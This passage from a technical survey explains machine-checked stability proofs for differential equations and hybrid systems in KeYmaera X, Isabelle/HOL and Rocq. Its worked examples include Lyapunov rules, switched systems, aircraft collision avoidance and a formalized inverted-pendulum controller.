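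Neither formula assumes that solutions exist for all time, since dL formulas cover each solution only for as long as it exists. This makes no difference for a stable origin, because a solution that starts close enough stays in a bounded region, so it cannot go to infinity and must exist for all time.

### Lyapunov's theorem as a proof rule

Tan and Platzer's rule reduces the stability formula to two conditions on a candidate V:

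f(0) = 0 and V(0) = 0

∃γ>0 ∀x (0 < ‖x‖² ≤ γ² → V > 0 ∧ V′ ≤ 0)

Neither condition contains a box or diamond, so quantifier elimination can in principle decide both if f and V are polynomials. Tan and Platzer derive the rule from the existing axioms, so it adds nothing to the prover's kernel.

The appendix of *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* gives the derivation, which begins with three steps of arithmetic. The first step shrinks γ until it is at most ε. Second, V is positive on the sphere of radius γ, so it has a positive minimum k there. Third, V is zero at the origin, so some δ < γ makes V < k throughout the δ-ball. A textbook justifies the second step by a theorem about continuous functions on closed and bounded sets, but for a particular polynomial V, an algorithm can check the step as a statement about real numbers.

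Only the rest of the argument concerns motion. As in the first section, V cannot increase, so a trajectory that starts with V < k never reaches the sphere. In dL, the proof uses differential cuts to add the necessary facts to the domain one at a time. For the damped oscillator in the first section, with V = x² + xv + v², the values are k = ½γ² and δ = γ/√3.

If V′ is strictly negative away from the origin, a second rule gives asymptotic stability. Suppose a trajectory in the γ-ball never came within ε of the origin. It would stay in the shell between the two radii, where V′ has a negative maximum. V would keep falling at least that fast, which is impossible because V has a minimum on the shell.

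### The pendulum, hanging and upright

Tan and Platzer's main example is a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, simplified by replacing sin θ with θ:

θ′ = ω, ω′ = −aθ − bω

The constant a > 0 depends on gravity and the rod's length, and b ≥ 0 is friction. The Lyapunov candidate is V = ½aθ² + ¼((bθ + ω)² + ω²), with Lie derivative V′ = −½b(aθ² + ω²). Without friction, V is the energy and stays constant, which proves stability only. The second rule applies when there is friction, because V′ is then negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. A real-arithmetic proof covers the conditions for all permitted a and b at once.

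For the upright pendulum, gravity pushes the angle away from zero, so the equation has +aθ in place of −aθ. A controller applies the opposing torque k₁θ + k₂ω, which gives

ω′ = −(k₁ − a)θ − (b + k₂)ω

This is the hanging pendulum with new constants, so the same Lyapunov function V works after substitution. The KeYmaera X proof covers every controller with k₁ > a and k₂ > −b.

### How the notions relate

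Tan and Platzer derive similar rules for stronger kinds of stability:

| Property of the origin | What to prove about V, besides f(0) = 0 |
|---|---|
| stable | V(0) = 0; near the origin, V > 0 and V′ ≤ 0 |
| asymptotically stable | the same, with V′ < 0 |
| exponentially stable | near the origin, k₁²‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ k₂²‖x‖² and V′ ≤ −2k₃V, for positive constants k₁, k₂, k₃ |
| globally asymptotically stable | V(0) = 0; V > 0 and V′ < 0 everywhere else; every region V ≤ c is bounded |

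(The bounds in the third row already imply that V(0) = 0 and, with the condition on V′, that the origin is an equilibrium.)

Exponential stability requires ‖x‖ to stay below a decaying exponential, which is not a polynomial. The dL formula therefore adds a variable y that starts at α²‖x‖² and follows y′ = −2βy, and it requires ‖x‖² ≤ y throughout. Tan and Platzer also prove in dL that exponential stability implies asymptotic stability.

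With a = b = 1, the simplified pendulum is the oscillator from the first section. Their V gives a bound of 2e^(−t/4) times the starting distance, while the V in that section gave √3·e^(−t/2) times the starting distance. At time 10 these factors are about 0.16 and 0.012. Both are correct, but the choice of V affects how fast a recovery the proof guarantees. Both bounds hold from any starting state of the simplified equation. Neither can hold globally for a real pendulum, because it can also rest upright.

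Working at this level of detail exposed mistakes in published conditions. A remark in Hassan Khalil's 1992 textbook *Nonlinear Systems* suggests that Lyapunov's conditions also prove the stability of any closed invariant set. Tan and Platzer's counterexample is y′ = y, t′ = 1, with the set y = 0 and V = y²e^(−2t). V is zero on the set, positive elsewhere and constant along trajectories, yet y grows exponentially. The set is an infinitely long line, so their corrected rule, which requires a bounded set, excludes it. They also found that Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate's 2020 paper on generating Lyapunov functions omits V(0) = 0 from its list of conditions. Without that condition, the constant V = 1 would count as a proof that the unstable system x′ = x is stable. The generated functions were unaffected because the method guaranteed V(0) = 0 anyway.

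Although the conditions are decidable, not all the proofs were automatic. For a simplified jet engine, Tan and Platzer had to choose values for some quantified variables by hand. A nonlinear system with six variables needed substantial manual arithmetic. A spinning rigid body with friction needed a separate argument based on kinetic energy, because its target set is an entire axis of rotation and no general rule for asymptotic stability covered unbounded sets.

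### When switching destroys stability

Many controllers switch between several differential equations, called modes. Even if every mode is stable, the switched system may not be. Tan and Platzer (2021), in *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs*, use a textbook example:

Mode A: x′ = −x/8 − y, y′ = 2x − y/8

Mode B: x′ = −x/8 − 2y, y′ = x − y/8

Both modes spiral counterclockwise into the origin, but A's spirals are stretched along the y-axis and B's along the x-axis. A quarter turn in mode A takes the system from (1, 0) to about (0, 1.23), and a quarter turn in mode B then takes it to about (−1.52, 0). If the system keeps switching modes at each axis, its distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 2.3 with every full turn.

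A hybrid program for unrestricted switching is a loop that chooses a mode and follows it for any length of time. The stability formula has this program in the box in place of the single equation. The proof then needs a loop invariant, typically that V is below some level and the state is within ε.

Tan and Platzer prove two repairs in KeYmaera X. The first allows mode A only where xy ≤ 0 and mode B only where xy ≥ 0. The function x² + y² then decreases in both modes, since its derivative only has to be negative where the mode is allowed. The second repair makes the system stay in each mode for at least 3 time units. Its proof uses 2x² + y² for A and x² + 2y² for B, each of which decays like e^(−t/4) in its own mode. At a switch, the new function is at most twice the old one. Over 3 time units it shrinks to 47% of its value, which more than cancels the doubling. By this argument, any waiting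 time above 4 ln 2, about 2.77, would be enough.

For attraction, a diamond no longer works, because it would mean only that some sequence of switches brings the state close to the origin. Tan, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, use a box and a clock t instead:

∀ε>0 ∀δ>0 ∃T≥0 ∀x (‖x‖² < δ² → [t := 0; α] (t ≥ T → ‖x‖² < ε²))

where α is the switching program with t′ = 1 added to every mode. The weakness of this formula is that it demands nothing of runs that end before T. If every run of a model gets stuck before some fixed time, the model satisfies the formula without converging to anything. Tan and Platzer give decidable conditions that rule out stuck states, but neither paper proves that runs can continue forever. In particular, they do not exclude infinitely many switches in a finite time.

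Tan and colleagues automated these proofs with about 2,700 lines of code outside the kernel. For some kinds of switching, the software also searches for Lyapunov functions numerically, and KeYmaera X checks the results exactly. The software proved both stability and attraction for eight of ten examples from the literature, in 2 to 20 seconds per proof. One example failed because the search found no function free of numerical errors. For the other, the stability proof took 257 seconds and the attraction proof did not finish in reasonable time. These systems were small, with two or three variables and at most four modes. The number of conditions can grow with the square of the number of modes.

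In three harder cases, a person had to design the invariants. For a cruise controller with six modes, the tool Stabhyli generated a Lyapunov function that was slightly wrong. Tan and colleagues removed the terms with tiny coefficients and checked that the remaining function satisfied the conditions exactly. For an aircraft controller with five unspecified parameters, they guided the arithmetic by hand because automated solvers handle it poorly. The original pen-and-paper proof used LaSalle's principle, which they avoided by adding a cross term to V, as in the oscillator example. The third case was Brockett's integrator, a standard model related to parking a unicycle, which no continuous feedback law can stabilize. The controller must steer away from one axis before it can approach the origin, so the invariant has to treat the two phases separately.

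### A proof for engineers to read

Gleirscher and colleagues rework Tan and Platzer's proof for the inverted pendulum as a tutorial for control engineers, dividing it into three parts. The first splits asymptotic stability into stability and attraction, and proves stability with a level set of V that fits inside the ε-ball. The second shows that the state gets arbitrarily close to the equilibrium because V keeps decreasing. The third combines these results, using stability to show that the state stays close once it is close enough.

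They also replace the single Lyapunov function with a family. In their simplified model, θ′ = ω and ω′ = dθ + bω, where d and b are negative and include the controller's effect. Up to a constant factor,

V = −(d + bq)θ² + 2qθω + ω²

V′ = 2qdθ² + 2(q + b)ω²

The first coefficient of V is chosen to cancel the θω terms in V′. Any q between 0 and −b then makes V positive and V′ negative away from the equilibrium. The midpoint, q = −b/2, gives Tan and Platzer's function again, apart from the constant factor. Gleirscher and colleagues give the prover such constraints as an explicit assumption. An engineer can then change the controller and rerun the proof, which will probably fail if the constraints are too weak.

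They conclude that a main reason engineers rarely use such tools is that the proofs are hard to understand. A machine-checked proof contains far more detail than engineers normally write, yet the user must understand the steps to choose the cuts. They recommend presenting proofs at the level of their key steps and letting users view several branches side by side. This diagnosis is plausible, but it is based on working through one proof rather than on a study of engineers.

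### What dL cannot state directly

Variables and quantifiers in dL range over real numbers. The grammars in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) and *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) build terms only from variables, constants, sums and products, and extensions add only particular functions. A single dL formula can therefore cover every simplified pendulum, because two numbers describe each one, but not every differential equation x' = f(x), because that would require a variable that stands for the function f.

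Lyapunov's theorem is thus a rule with slots for f and V, and each use of it produces a theorem about one system or one family with numerical parameters. That is usually enough for an engineer with a particular machine. The converse theorem, that an asymptotically stable equilibrium has a Lyapunov function under mild conditions on f, is hard to express in dL because it asserts that some function V exists. The placeholders in dL's axioms can stand for any function, but they cannot be used to state that a suitable one exists.

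Control theory also treats components as operators, which turn a whole input signal into a whole output signal. The small-gain theorem, which gives a condition for a feedback loop of two such components to be stable, quantifies over both signals and operators. Systems whose state is a function are just as awkward, because a dL state is a finite list of numbers. The state of a heated rod is the temperature at every point along it, and the state of a system with a time delay includes a stretch of its past. Dividing the rod into ten pieces and proving something about their ten temperatures would give a theorem about the approximation, not the rod. General results of this kind need a logic in which variables can stand for functions and function spaces, as they can in Isabelle/HOL, Rocq and Lean.

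## Isabelle/HOL: hybrid programs on a general mathematics library

In Isabelle/HOL a variable can stand for a function, so a hybrid program can be an ordinary function and the rules of dL can be theorems about it. *IsaVODEs* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework that works this way. Users write hybrid programs much as they would in KeYmaera X, but the definitions use Isabelle's existing analysis library, and Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs.

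### Programs as functions on states

Bohrer and colleagues used a deep embedding of dL for their soundness proof. In a shallow embedding, a program is identified with its meaning: a function that takes a starting state s to the set of states in which a run from s can end. For two programs α and β,

(α ∪ β)(s) = α(s) ∪ β(s)

(α; β)(s) = the union of the sets β(r) for all r in α(s)

A test ?Q maps a state s to {s} if Q holds at s, and to the empty set otherwise. A differential equation with domain Q maps s to the set of all states X(t) such that X is a solution starting at s, t is at least 0, and Q holds along X from time 0 to t.

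A condition on states is also a function, with the values true and false. By definition, [α]P is true at s if P is true at every state in α(s). The rule [α ∪ β]P ↔ [α]P ∧ [β]P, an axiom in KeYmaera X, therefore needs a proof here, but the proof is short because a state belongs to α(s) ∪ β(s) exactly when it belongs to α(s) or to β(s). Isabelle's simplifier can then apply the rule automatically. Each such step turns a condition on a program's final states into a condition on its starting states, which is why this kind of semantics is called "predicate transformer" semantics. Most specifications in IsaVODEs are Hoare triples {P} α {Q}, which mean P → [α]Q.

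A diamond claim about a differential equation requires a solution and a time t such that the domain condition holds up to t and P holds at t. The article misprints this law with "implies" instead of "and", which would make the claim true whenever some motion leaves the domain. The misprint is harmless, but a reader may miss this kind of error. Isabelle's kernel would catch it, because the misprinted version contradicts the definition and so cannot be a theorem.

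A shallow embedding cannot express results about the logic itself, as a deep one can, but its programs can use any function that Isabelle's library defines. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sines and exponentials, which KeYmaera X needed an extension to handle but Isabelle had had for years.

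### Variables, frames and derivatives

If a state can be an element of any set, variables need a definition, and IsaVODEs represents them as lenses. A lens for the variable x consists of two functions, one that reads x's value in a state and one that returns the state with a new value for x. These functions must satisfy three laws: reading after writing gives the value just written, a second write overwrites the first, and writing back the value just read leaves the state unchanged. Two variables are independent if the order of writing to them doesn't affect the resulting state.

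The state can then hold more than numbers. In a model of an autonomous boat, Huerta y Munive and colleagues store the position, velocity and acceleration as vectors, along with a list of waypoints and a set of obstacle locations. Only the variables that a differential equation changes, called its frame, need enough structure for derivatives to be defined. All other variables stay constant while the equation runs. The boat's requested speed is one of these, so if it is positive at the start, it stays positive, and proving this requires no calculus.

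Proving invariants in the style of dL requires Lie derivatives, but one cannot differentiate with respect to a list of waypoints, so the framework uses framed Fréchet derivatives. A Fréchet derivative is the linear map that best approximates a function near a point. In finitely many dimensions, it is given by the matrix of partial derivatives. The framed version differentiates only with respect to the variables in the frame, holding everything else fixed, and applies the resulting map to the direction given by the differential equation. For z², this gives 2z if z′ = 1, 4z if z′ = 2, and 0 if z is outside the frame. The usual rules for sums, products and powers are theorems about these derivatives, as are dL's rules for differential invariants.

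Some invariants cannot be proved from the sign of the derivative alone. For example, g ≥ 0 is invariant under g′ = −g, but the derivative has the wrong sign, as with the coasting car earlier. IsaVODEs has a version of the differential ghost rule and derives Darboux rules from it, so the user does not have to find a ghost variable. Under one of these rules, e ≥ 0 is invariant if e′ ≥ c·e for some constant c. In the example, e is g and c is −1. The ghost rule in IsaVODEs is narrower than dL's because the coefficients in the equation for the new variable must be constant, whereas in dL they can depend on the other variables.

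### Certifying a flow

A user can supply a formula for the flow instead of finding an invariant. Isabelle must then check that the formula solves the differential equation and that no other solution exists. The restricted syntax of dL guarantees uniqueness, but Isabelle allows any function on the right-hand side. For example, x′ = √|x| with x(0) = 0 has both the constant solution x(t) = 0 and the solution x(t) = t²/4. A proof that considered only the constant solution would wrongly conclude that x never changes.

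The Picard–Lindelöf theorem rules this out if the right-hand side f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near each point there is a constant L with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|. The function √|x| does not meet this condition at 0, where its graph is infinitely steep. Users of earlier versions of the framework had to find L themselves. Huerta y Munive and colleagues proved that every continuously differentiable function is locally Lipschitz and wrote a tactic that applies this result. The tactic works automatically for linear systems, but they leave extending it to nonlinear ones for future work.

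A command can get the formula by sending the equation to the Wolfram Engine or to SageMath, an open-source algebra system, and translating the answer back for Isabelle to check by differentiation. The method fails if the solution contains a function that Isabelle lacks, such as a Bessel function. It also fails if the solution is undefined at some time, unless the user restricts the time interval by hand.

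### The library underneath

*Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) traces Isabelle's differential-equation library back to Immler and Hölzl, who formalized the Picard–Lindelöf theorem. Later additions include verified reachability analysis, results on the Lorenz attractor, and the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which describes the long-term behaviour of trajectories in a plane.

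The Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees a solution only for some possibly short time. Joining these local solutions gives the maximal solution, which runs as long as any solution can. The flow is defined for each starting state and every time in that state's maximal interval. *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019), a forerunner of IsaVODEs, derives that if solutions exist for all time, following the flow for t₂ and then for t₁ gives the same state as following it for t₁ + t₂.

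The study of the SIR equations, a standard model of epidemics, shows how to prove that solutions last. With S for the susceptible, I for the infected and R for the recovered, the equations are

S′ = −βSI, I′ = βSI − γI, R′ = γI

The three rates add up to zero, so the total population is constant. If none of the three numbers becomes negative, each stays between 0 and the total. A solution of these equations can end at a finite time only by going to infinity, so a bounded one never ends. To avoid a circular argument, the proof has to first show that the numbers are nonnegative on finite intervals where the solution is already known to exist, and only then extend the solution.

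The library also covers Poincaré maps. A Poincaré map takes each point on a surface that trajectories cross to the point where its trajectory next crosses the surface. A periodic orbit corresponds to a point that returns to itself after one or more applications of the map. Computing such a map numerically introduces errors, so a verified solver returns an enclosure, a set that provably contains every true trajectory from a given set of starting points. Immler proved such a solver correct in Isabelle, including its treatment of rounding. He used it to certify the computations behind Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection, is chaotic. Qian and Platzer instead leave their numerical tools unverified and check a proof for each result.

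Isabelle's logic can also express the theorems about signals and operators that dL cannot. Jasim and Veres (2017) used it to prove the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a feedback loop of two components is stable if the product of their gains is less than one. A component's gain is the factor by which it can amplify a signal.

### Two aircraft at the same altitude

Huerta y Munive and colleagues introduce their framework with an example of collision avoidance. An aircraft flies at constant speed p and can turn at rate ω. An intruder flies straight at constant speed q. Seen from the first aircraft, whose nose points along the x-axis, the intruder is at (x, y) and heads in the direction θ. The equations are

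x′ = q cos θ − p + ωy

y′ = q sin θ − ωx

θ′ = −ω

The controller either flies straight, if a condition I holds, or turns at rate 1, if a condition J holds:

ctrl: (ω := 0; ?I) ∪ (ω := 1; ?J)

I: qx sin θ − (q cos θ − p)y > p + q

J: x sin θ − y cos θ > 1 + p(1 − cos θ)

J is written here with ω = 1 and divided by q. The specification {x² + y² > 0} (ctrl; plant)∗ {x² + y² > 0} means that two aircraft that start at different points never meet.

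The proof handles the two choices separately. After the controller runs, either ω = 0 and I holds, or ω = 1 and J holds. In straight flight θ is constant, and the left side of I changes at the rate

q sin θ (q cos θ − p) − (q cos θ − p) q sin θ = 0,

so I remains true. In a turn, x sin θ − y cos θ changes at the rate −p sin θ. The right side of J changes at the same rate, because θ′ = −1, so J remains true as well. It remains to show that neither condition is compatible with a collision. At x = y = 0 the left sides of I and J are both 0, but the right sides are positive, since cos θ is at most 1.

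In Isabelle this takes about 16 lines. The user names the invariants, and a tactic computes and compares the derivatives. The final step in the turning case needs facts about cosines, which the tool Sledgehammer finds by sending the statement to outside provers. Isabelle then reconstructs the proof for its own kernel, so no outside prover has to be trusted.

The invariants imply more than the specification requires. The left side of I is the relative speed multiplied by the distance at which the intruder's straight path would miss the aircraft. Since the relative speed is at most p + q, that distance is greater than 1. J also implies a distance greater than 1, because x sin θ − y cos θ never exceeds the distance between the aircraft. The same invariants would therefore prove x² + y² > 1 throughout every flight that passes the controller's tests, which is more useful because aircraft have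 physical size.

The theorem also gives a meaningful guarantee only for aircraft that start with I or J true. From such a state the controller always has a permitted choice. But suppose the intruder is straight ahead and flying directly toward the aircraft, so that y = 0 and θ = π. Both left sides are then 0, so both tests fail, however far away the intruder is. The model has no run in which any time passes, so the specification is vacuously true. dL's tests have the same problem, as described earlier, and moving to a general proof assistant does not remove it.

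### The cost of real arithmetic

Another example, a simplified rocket, shows what work remains once the calculus is automatic. The fuel m decreases at a constant rate k from m₀, and the acceleration equals the remaining fuel, so m′ = −k, v′ = m and y′ = v. The height at time t is m₀t²/2 − kt³/6, with a maximum of 2m₀³/(3k²) at t = 2m₀/k. Huerta y Munive and colleagues use a diamond to prove that the rocket can reach any height below the maximum, and a box to prove that it never goes higher.

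The box proof takes three lines, but it relies on a separate lemma that m₀t²/2 − kt³/6 ≤ 2m₀³/(3k²) for all t ≥ 0. That lemma takes about 45 lines and uses a theorem on derivatives and increasing functions that the team had to add to the framework. A much shorter proof exists. The right side minus the left side equals

(k/6)(t − 2m₀/k)²(t + m₀/k),

which is never negative. An automatic search for identities of this kind would reduce the lemma to a line or two, and quantifier elimination decides such inequalities without any help from the user.

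(The example also shows how little the arithmetic reveals about the model. The fuel runs out at t = m₀/k, halfway to the time of maximum height, and is negative after that. With the domain condition m ≥ 0, the rocket would get only half as high, and the reachability claim would be false. The article does say that the model is not accurate.)

The team's larger evaluation confirms that arithmetic takes the most work. They tried 66 benchmark problems, most of them small, with about two continuous variables on average and at most six. They proved 58 entirely in Isabelle and four more with help from an outside algebra system. Supplying a solution worked for 39 problems, and the others needed invariants or direct work with Isabelle's analysis library. Excluding additional lemmas about real numbers, the median proof was three lines long and the longest was 98. Of the 62 problems solved at least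 in part, 23 needed such lemmas.

### The provers compared

The benchmarks come from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition held yearly for tools that verify hybrid systems. In the theorem-proving category, a tool can receive only the problem, the problem with hints such as loop invariants, or a complete proof script. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the latest results:

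| Benchmark set | KeYmaera X, automatic | KeYmaera X, hints | KeYmaera X, scripts | HHL Prover | HHLPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid designs (61) | 50 | 49 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear equations (141) | 85 | 56 | 101 | – | 103 |
| Hybrid games (3) | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Case studies (8 attempted) | 5 | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| Simulink models (5) | – | – | – | – | 5 |

HHL Prover runs inside Isabelle/HOL and handles systems of communicating parallel processes. HHLPy, a related tool written in Python, does not support parallel processes and uses Z3 and the Wolfram Engine for arithmetic. Its users supply the invariants and the rules for differential equations, so its automation falls between hints and scripts. In dL a differential equation can stop at an arbitrary moment, but in these two tools it does not. Partly for this reason, HHLPy's developers could not translate eight of the 61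 small designs.

KeYmaera X automatically solved 59 nonlinear problems in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and 85 a year later. Over the same period, the number it solved with hints fell from 96 to 56 because a change to the command-line interface stopped the prover from falling back on full automation when a user's tactic failed. The counts for HHL Prover and HHLPy on these benchmarks have not changed since 2023, and HHL Prover's results still come from a 2020 version of Isabelle, so they are probably not new runs.

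The HHL developers added larger examples in 2026. They used HHLPy to prove that the level in a water tank with a switching valve stays between 190 and 1,100. HHLPy generated more than 690 proof obligations, and its solvers proved them all. In Isabelle, the team verified that a scheduler running in parallel with two tasks never lets both execute at once. They had to add lists to the prover to represent the queue of waiting tasks, which is straightforward in a general proof assistant.

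IsaVODEs did not take part in 2025 or 2026. Its most recent results are in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Mitsch, Sheng and colleagues, 2023). It solved 59 of the 61 small designs using scripts, and Isabelle's kernel checked 55 of these in full. For the other four, the team used the Wolfram Engine to confirm certain inequalities and entered them in Isabelle with the command "sorry", which accepts a statement without proof. KeYmaera X solved 52 of the same problems that year with Z3 as its only arithmetic tool, down from 60 the year before with the Wolfram Engine.

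Although KeYmaera X has a small kernel, all 60 of its successes relied on outside solvers for the arithmetic. Eight depended on a large commercial program, and the other 52 on Z3. IsaVODEs proved 55 problems with no outside solver in its trusted base, and it marks the gaps in the other four in the proof text, where anyone can search for them. The comparison is not quite fair to KeYmaera X, since better scripts might have helped Z3, but it does show that a general library can keep up on small problems. There is less evidence on the case studies. In 2023 the IsaVODEs team attempted only the train control system. They proved its basic safety property in full and a second property with the Wolfram Engine's help, but found no proof of the third.

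One benchmark, a door closer, has different proofs in KeYmaera X and IsaVODEs. The door obeys x′ = y, y′ = ax + by, with a < 0 and b ≤ 0. Both proofs show that if b² + 4a > 0, a door released from rest at x > 0 never swings past x = 0. (The oscillator in the first section, with a = b = −1, violates this condition and overshoots.) The KeYmaera X script defines w = (−b + √(b² + 4a))/2 and proves that −wx ≤ y ≤ 0 is invariant. This implies x ≥ 0 because w is positive. The IsaVODEs proof writes the system as a matrix equation, shows that the matrix is diagonalizable, and obtains the solution from the matrix exponential. This proof is longer, but its matrix lemmas also apply to other linear systems.

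Isabelle's openness lets users add matrices, derivative tests or lists as ordinary theorems, without waiting for the tool's developers or enlarging the trusted base. However, every inequality needs a proof the kernel can check, and current automation often does not find one. A fast, verified decision procedure for real arithmetic would help both general-purpose provers like Isabelle and dedicated ones like KeYmaera X. In 2026 Mitsch and colleagues still listed a verified procedure for KeYmaera X as under development.

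## Rocq: LaSalle's principle and a controller for the inverted pendulum

Friction removes energy from a machine only while the machine moves. This is why the energy of the damped oscillator in the first section, x′ = v and v′ = −x − v, was enough to prove stability but not convergence, and V needed a cross term. A suitable term can be hard to find for a nonlinear machine with several moving parts. LaSalle's invariance principle, published in 1960, lets one use the energy unchanged as V and work out where a trajectory could remain forever without losing energy. For the oscillator, such a trajectory would need v = 0 at all times. Then v′ = 0 too, so x = 0, and the only such trajectory is the rest state.

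### The principle and its proof

A state p is a limit point of a trajectory y if y keeps coming arbitrarily close to p, that is, if for every distance ε > 0 and every time T, y is within ε of p at some time after T. A trajectory that converges has a single limit point, while one that spirals toward a circle has the whole circle as its limit set.

Let K be a compact invariant set (in finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded), and let V be a function with V′ ≤ 0 on K. Let E be the set of states in K where V′ = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E. LaSalle's principle is that every trajectory starting in K converges to M, meaning its distance from M tends to zero.

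The proof follows one trajectory y. V never increases along y and is bounded on K, so V(y(t)) tends to some number c. By continuity, V = c at every limit point p of y. The limit set is also invariant. Solutions depend continuously on their starting points, so if y keeps returning near p, it also keeps returning near every state that the trajectory from p reaches. V therefore equals c along the trajectory from p, which gives V′(p) = 0. Hence the limit set is an invariant subset of E and lies inside M.

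It remains to show that y approaches its limit set. If it did not, y would be at least some fixed distance from that set at arbitrarily late times. By compactness, those distant states would have an accumulation point, which would be a limit point of y outside its limit set, and this is impossible.

### A version with weaker hypotheses

This argument proves more than LaSalle stated, from weaker assumptions. Cohen and Rouhling (2017), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle*, took advantage of this when they formalized it:

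| | LaSalle, 1960 | Rocq version |
|---|---|---|
| Equation x′ = F(x) | F(0) = 0, and F has continuous partial derivatives | solutions from K exist, are unique and depend continuously on the starting state |
| Space | n-dimensional | any normed vector space over the reals |
| V | continuous partial derivatives in K | differentiable in K; later, only continuous on K and differentiable along trajectories |
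| Trajectories converge to | M | the union of the limit sets of all trajectories from K, which lies inside M |

Restricting the conditions to K matters in practice, because a controller's formula may involve a division by zero elsewhere.

The theorem involves limits at a point, limits as time goes to infinity, and convergence to a set. Cohen and Rouhling covered all three with one definition based on filters, which are collections of sets that express what counts as "near". They also defined compactness through filters, which shortened the arguments about limit points, but they had to return to a textbook definition to prove that compact sets are bounded. The development has about 1,250 lines, of which only 250 concern limit sets and the principle.

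They assumed that solutions exist instead of proving it. Specifically, they assumed a function sol that gives a trajectory for each starting state, such that a function y starting in K solves the equation exactly when y = sol(y(0)). This equality covers all real times, including negative ones. If the equation constrained y only for t ≥ 0, changing y's values at negative times would give a different solution with the same starting state. No function sol could then satisfy the assumption, so the theorem would never apply.

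The 2017 version avoids this by requiring the equation to hold at all times, which excludes some harmless systems. For example, the solution of x′ = −x³ with x(0) = 1 is 1/√(1 + 2t), which converges to 0 as t increases but goes to infinity as t decreases to −½. Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function*, instead requires the equation only for t ≥ 0 and sets the values at negative times by y(−t) = 2y(0) − y(t), which keeps y differentiable at 0.

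### A pole on a cart

Rouhling's application is a pole with a weight at one end and a hinge at the other. The hinge sits on a cart, which a force f pushes along a straight track. Lozano, Fantoni and Block had published a controller for this system in 2000, with a proof on paper. Let M be the mass of the cart, m the weight's mass, l the pole's length, x the cart's position and θ the pole's angle from upright. The equations of motion are

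(M + m)x″ + mlθ″ cos θ − mlθ′² sin θ = f

x″ cos θ + lθ″ = g sin θ

The energy is

E = ½(M + m)x′² + mlx′θ′ cos θ + ½ml²θ′² + mgl(cos θ − 1).

It is 0 when the pole stands upright at rest and −2mgl when it hangs at rest, and the force changes it at the rate fx′. The controller should bring the energy to 0 and the cart back to x = 0, so Lozano and colleagues chose

V = ½k₁E² + ½k₂x′² + ½k₃x²

with positive constants. Differentiating gives V′ = x′(k₁Ef + k₂x″ + k₃x). They then chose the force that makes the bracket equal to −k₄x′, so that V′ = −k₄x′². Since x″ itself depends on f, solving for f produces a fraction:

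f = [k₂m sin θ (g cos θ − lθ′²) − (M + m sin²θ)(k₃x + k₄x′)] / [k₂ + (M + m sin²θ)k₁E]

V′ is zero whenever the cart stands still, whatever the pole is doing, so the proof needs LaSalle's principle. The set K contains the states in which V is at most a constant, chosen small enough to keep |E| below both k₂/(k₁(M + m)) and 2mgl. The first limit ensures that the denominator is not zero, and the second rules out states in which the pole hangs at rest.

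Rouhling's theorem is that from every start in K, the system converges to the set where

x = 0, x′ = 0 and ½lθ′² = g(1 − cos θ).

These states form the homoclinic orbit, on which the pole has exactly enough energy to reach the top. The pole falls away from upright, swings through the bottom and climbs back toward upright more and more slowly.

This is a weaker result than balancing the pole. On the orbit, the formula gives exactly the force that holds the cart still while the pole swings. A pole that starts on the orbit slightly off upright and moving away therefore swings all the way down, passing the bottom at about 6.3 radians per second when l = 1 metre. So the upright position is not Lyapunov stable under this controller, and keeping the pole there would require a different controller near the top. Rouhling calls the result a stability proof in the broader sense of convergence to a desired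 set.

The theorem also has to exclude a pole that hangs at rest, because when the cart is at x = 0 too, the numerator of f is zero and nothing moves.

### Repairs to the published proof

Lozano and colleagues' theorem was true, but Rouhling found several mistakes in the proof. One was that the published bound on V lacked the factor k₁. V must stay below B = ½k₁b², where b is the smaller of the two limits on |E|. With k₁ = ¼, the published bound would have allowed |E| to come close to 2b, where the denominator may vanish or the pole may hang at rest.

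Another part of the proof was circular. V does not increase as long as the force is defined, the force is defined as long as the state stays in K, and the state stays in K because V does not increase. Rouhling avoided the circularity by noting that the force is defined wherever V < B, a larger region than K. Suppose V reached B, and let s be the first time it did. The force was defined before s, so V did not increase and V(s) ≤ V(0) < B, which contradicts V(s) = B.

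Lozano and colleagues also differentiated equations that held only at a single instant. That is invalid, since sin t is zero at t = 0 but its derivative there is 1. In one place the equation in fact held for a short interval, which justified the step. Elsewhere the step could not be repaired, so Rouhling wrote a simpler argument. On the limit set the cart stands still, so x and E are constant. Suppose E is not zero. Then the force is constant too, and at each moment cos θ must be a root of one of two fixed quadratic equations. It can take at most four values, and since it varies continuously, it must be constant. So the pole is motionless and vertical. If it is upright, E = 0, which contradicts the assumption, and K excludes a pole hanging at rest. Therefore E must be zero.

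The formalization added about 2,500 lines to the proof of LaSalle's principle, of which only about 1,000 define the pendulum and prove the theorem. Much of the rest is general mathematics, including a tool that computes derivatives automatically and about 500 lines that give vectors a norm and related structure.

The proof still assumes that solutions exist, are unique and depend continuously on their initial values. It also describes the state by the five numbers x, x′, cos θ, sin θ and θ′. Rouhling (2019) acknowledges in *Outils pour la Formalisation en Analyse Classique* that no formal proof connects this version to the original equations of motion.

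### Which real numbers?

Makarov and Spitters had already formalized the Picard–Lindelöf theorem in Rocq, but with a different definition of the real numbers. They used CoRN, a constructive library that represents real numbers as sequences of rational approximations. Programs can compute with these numbers, but no program can decide in general whether two of them are equal. Rocq's standard library introduces the real numbers by axioms, one of which makes any two numbers comparable. This brings proofs closer to ordinary mathematics, but the numbers cannot be computed.

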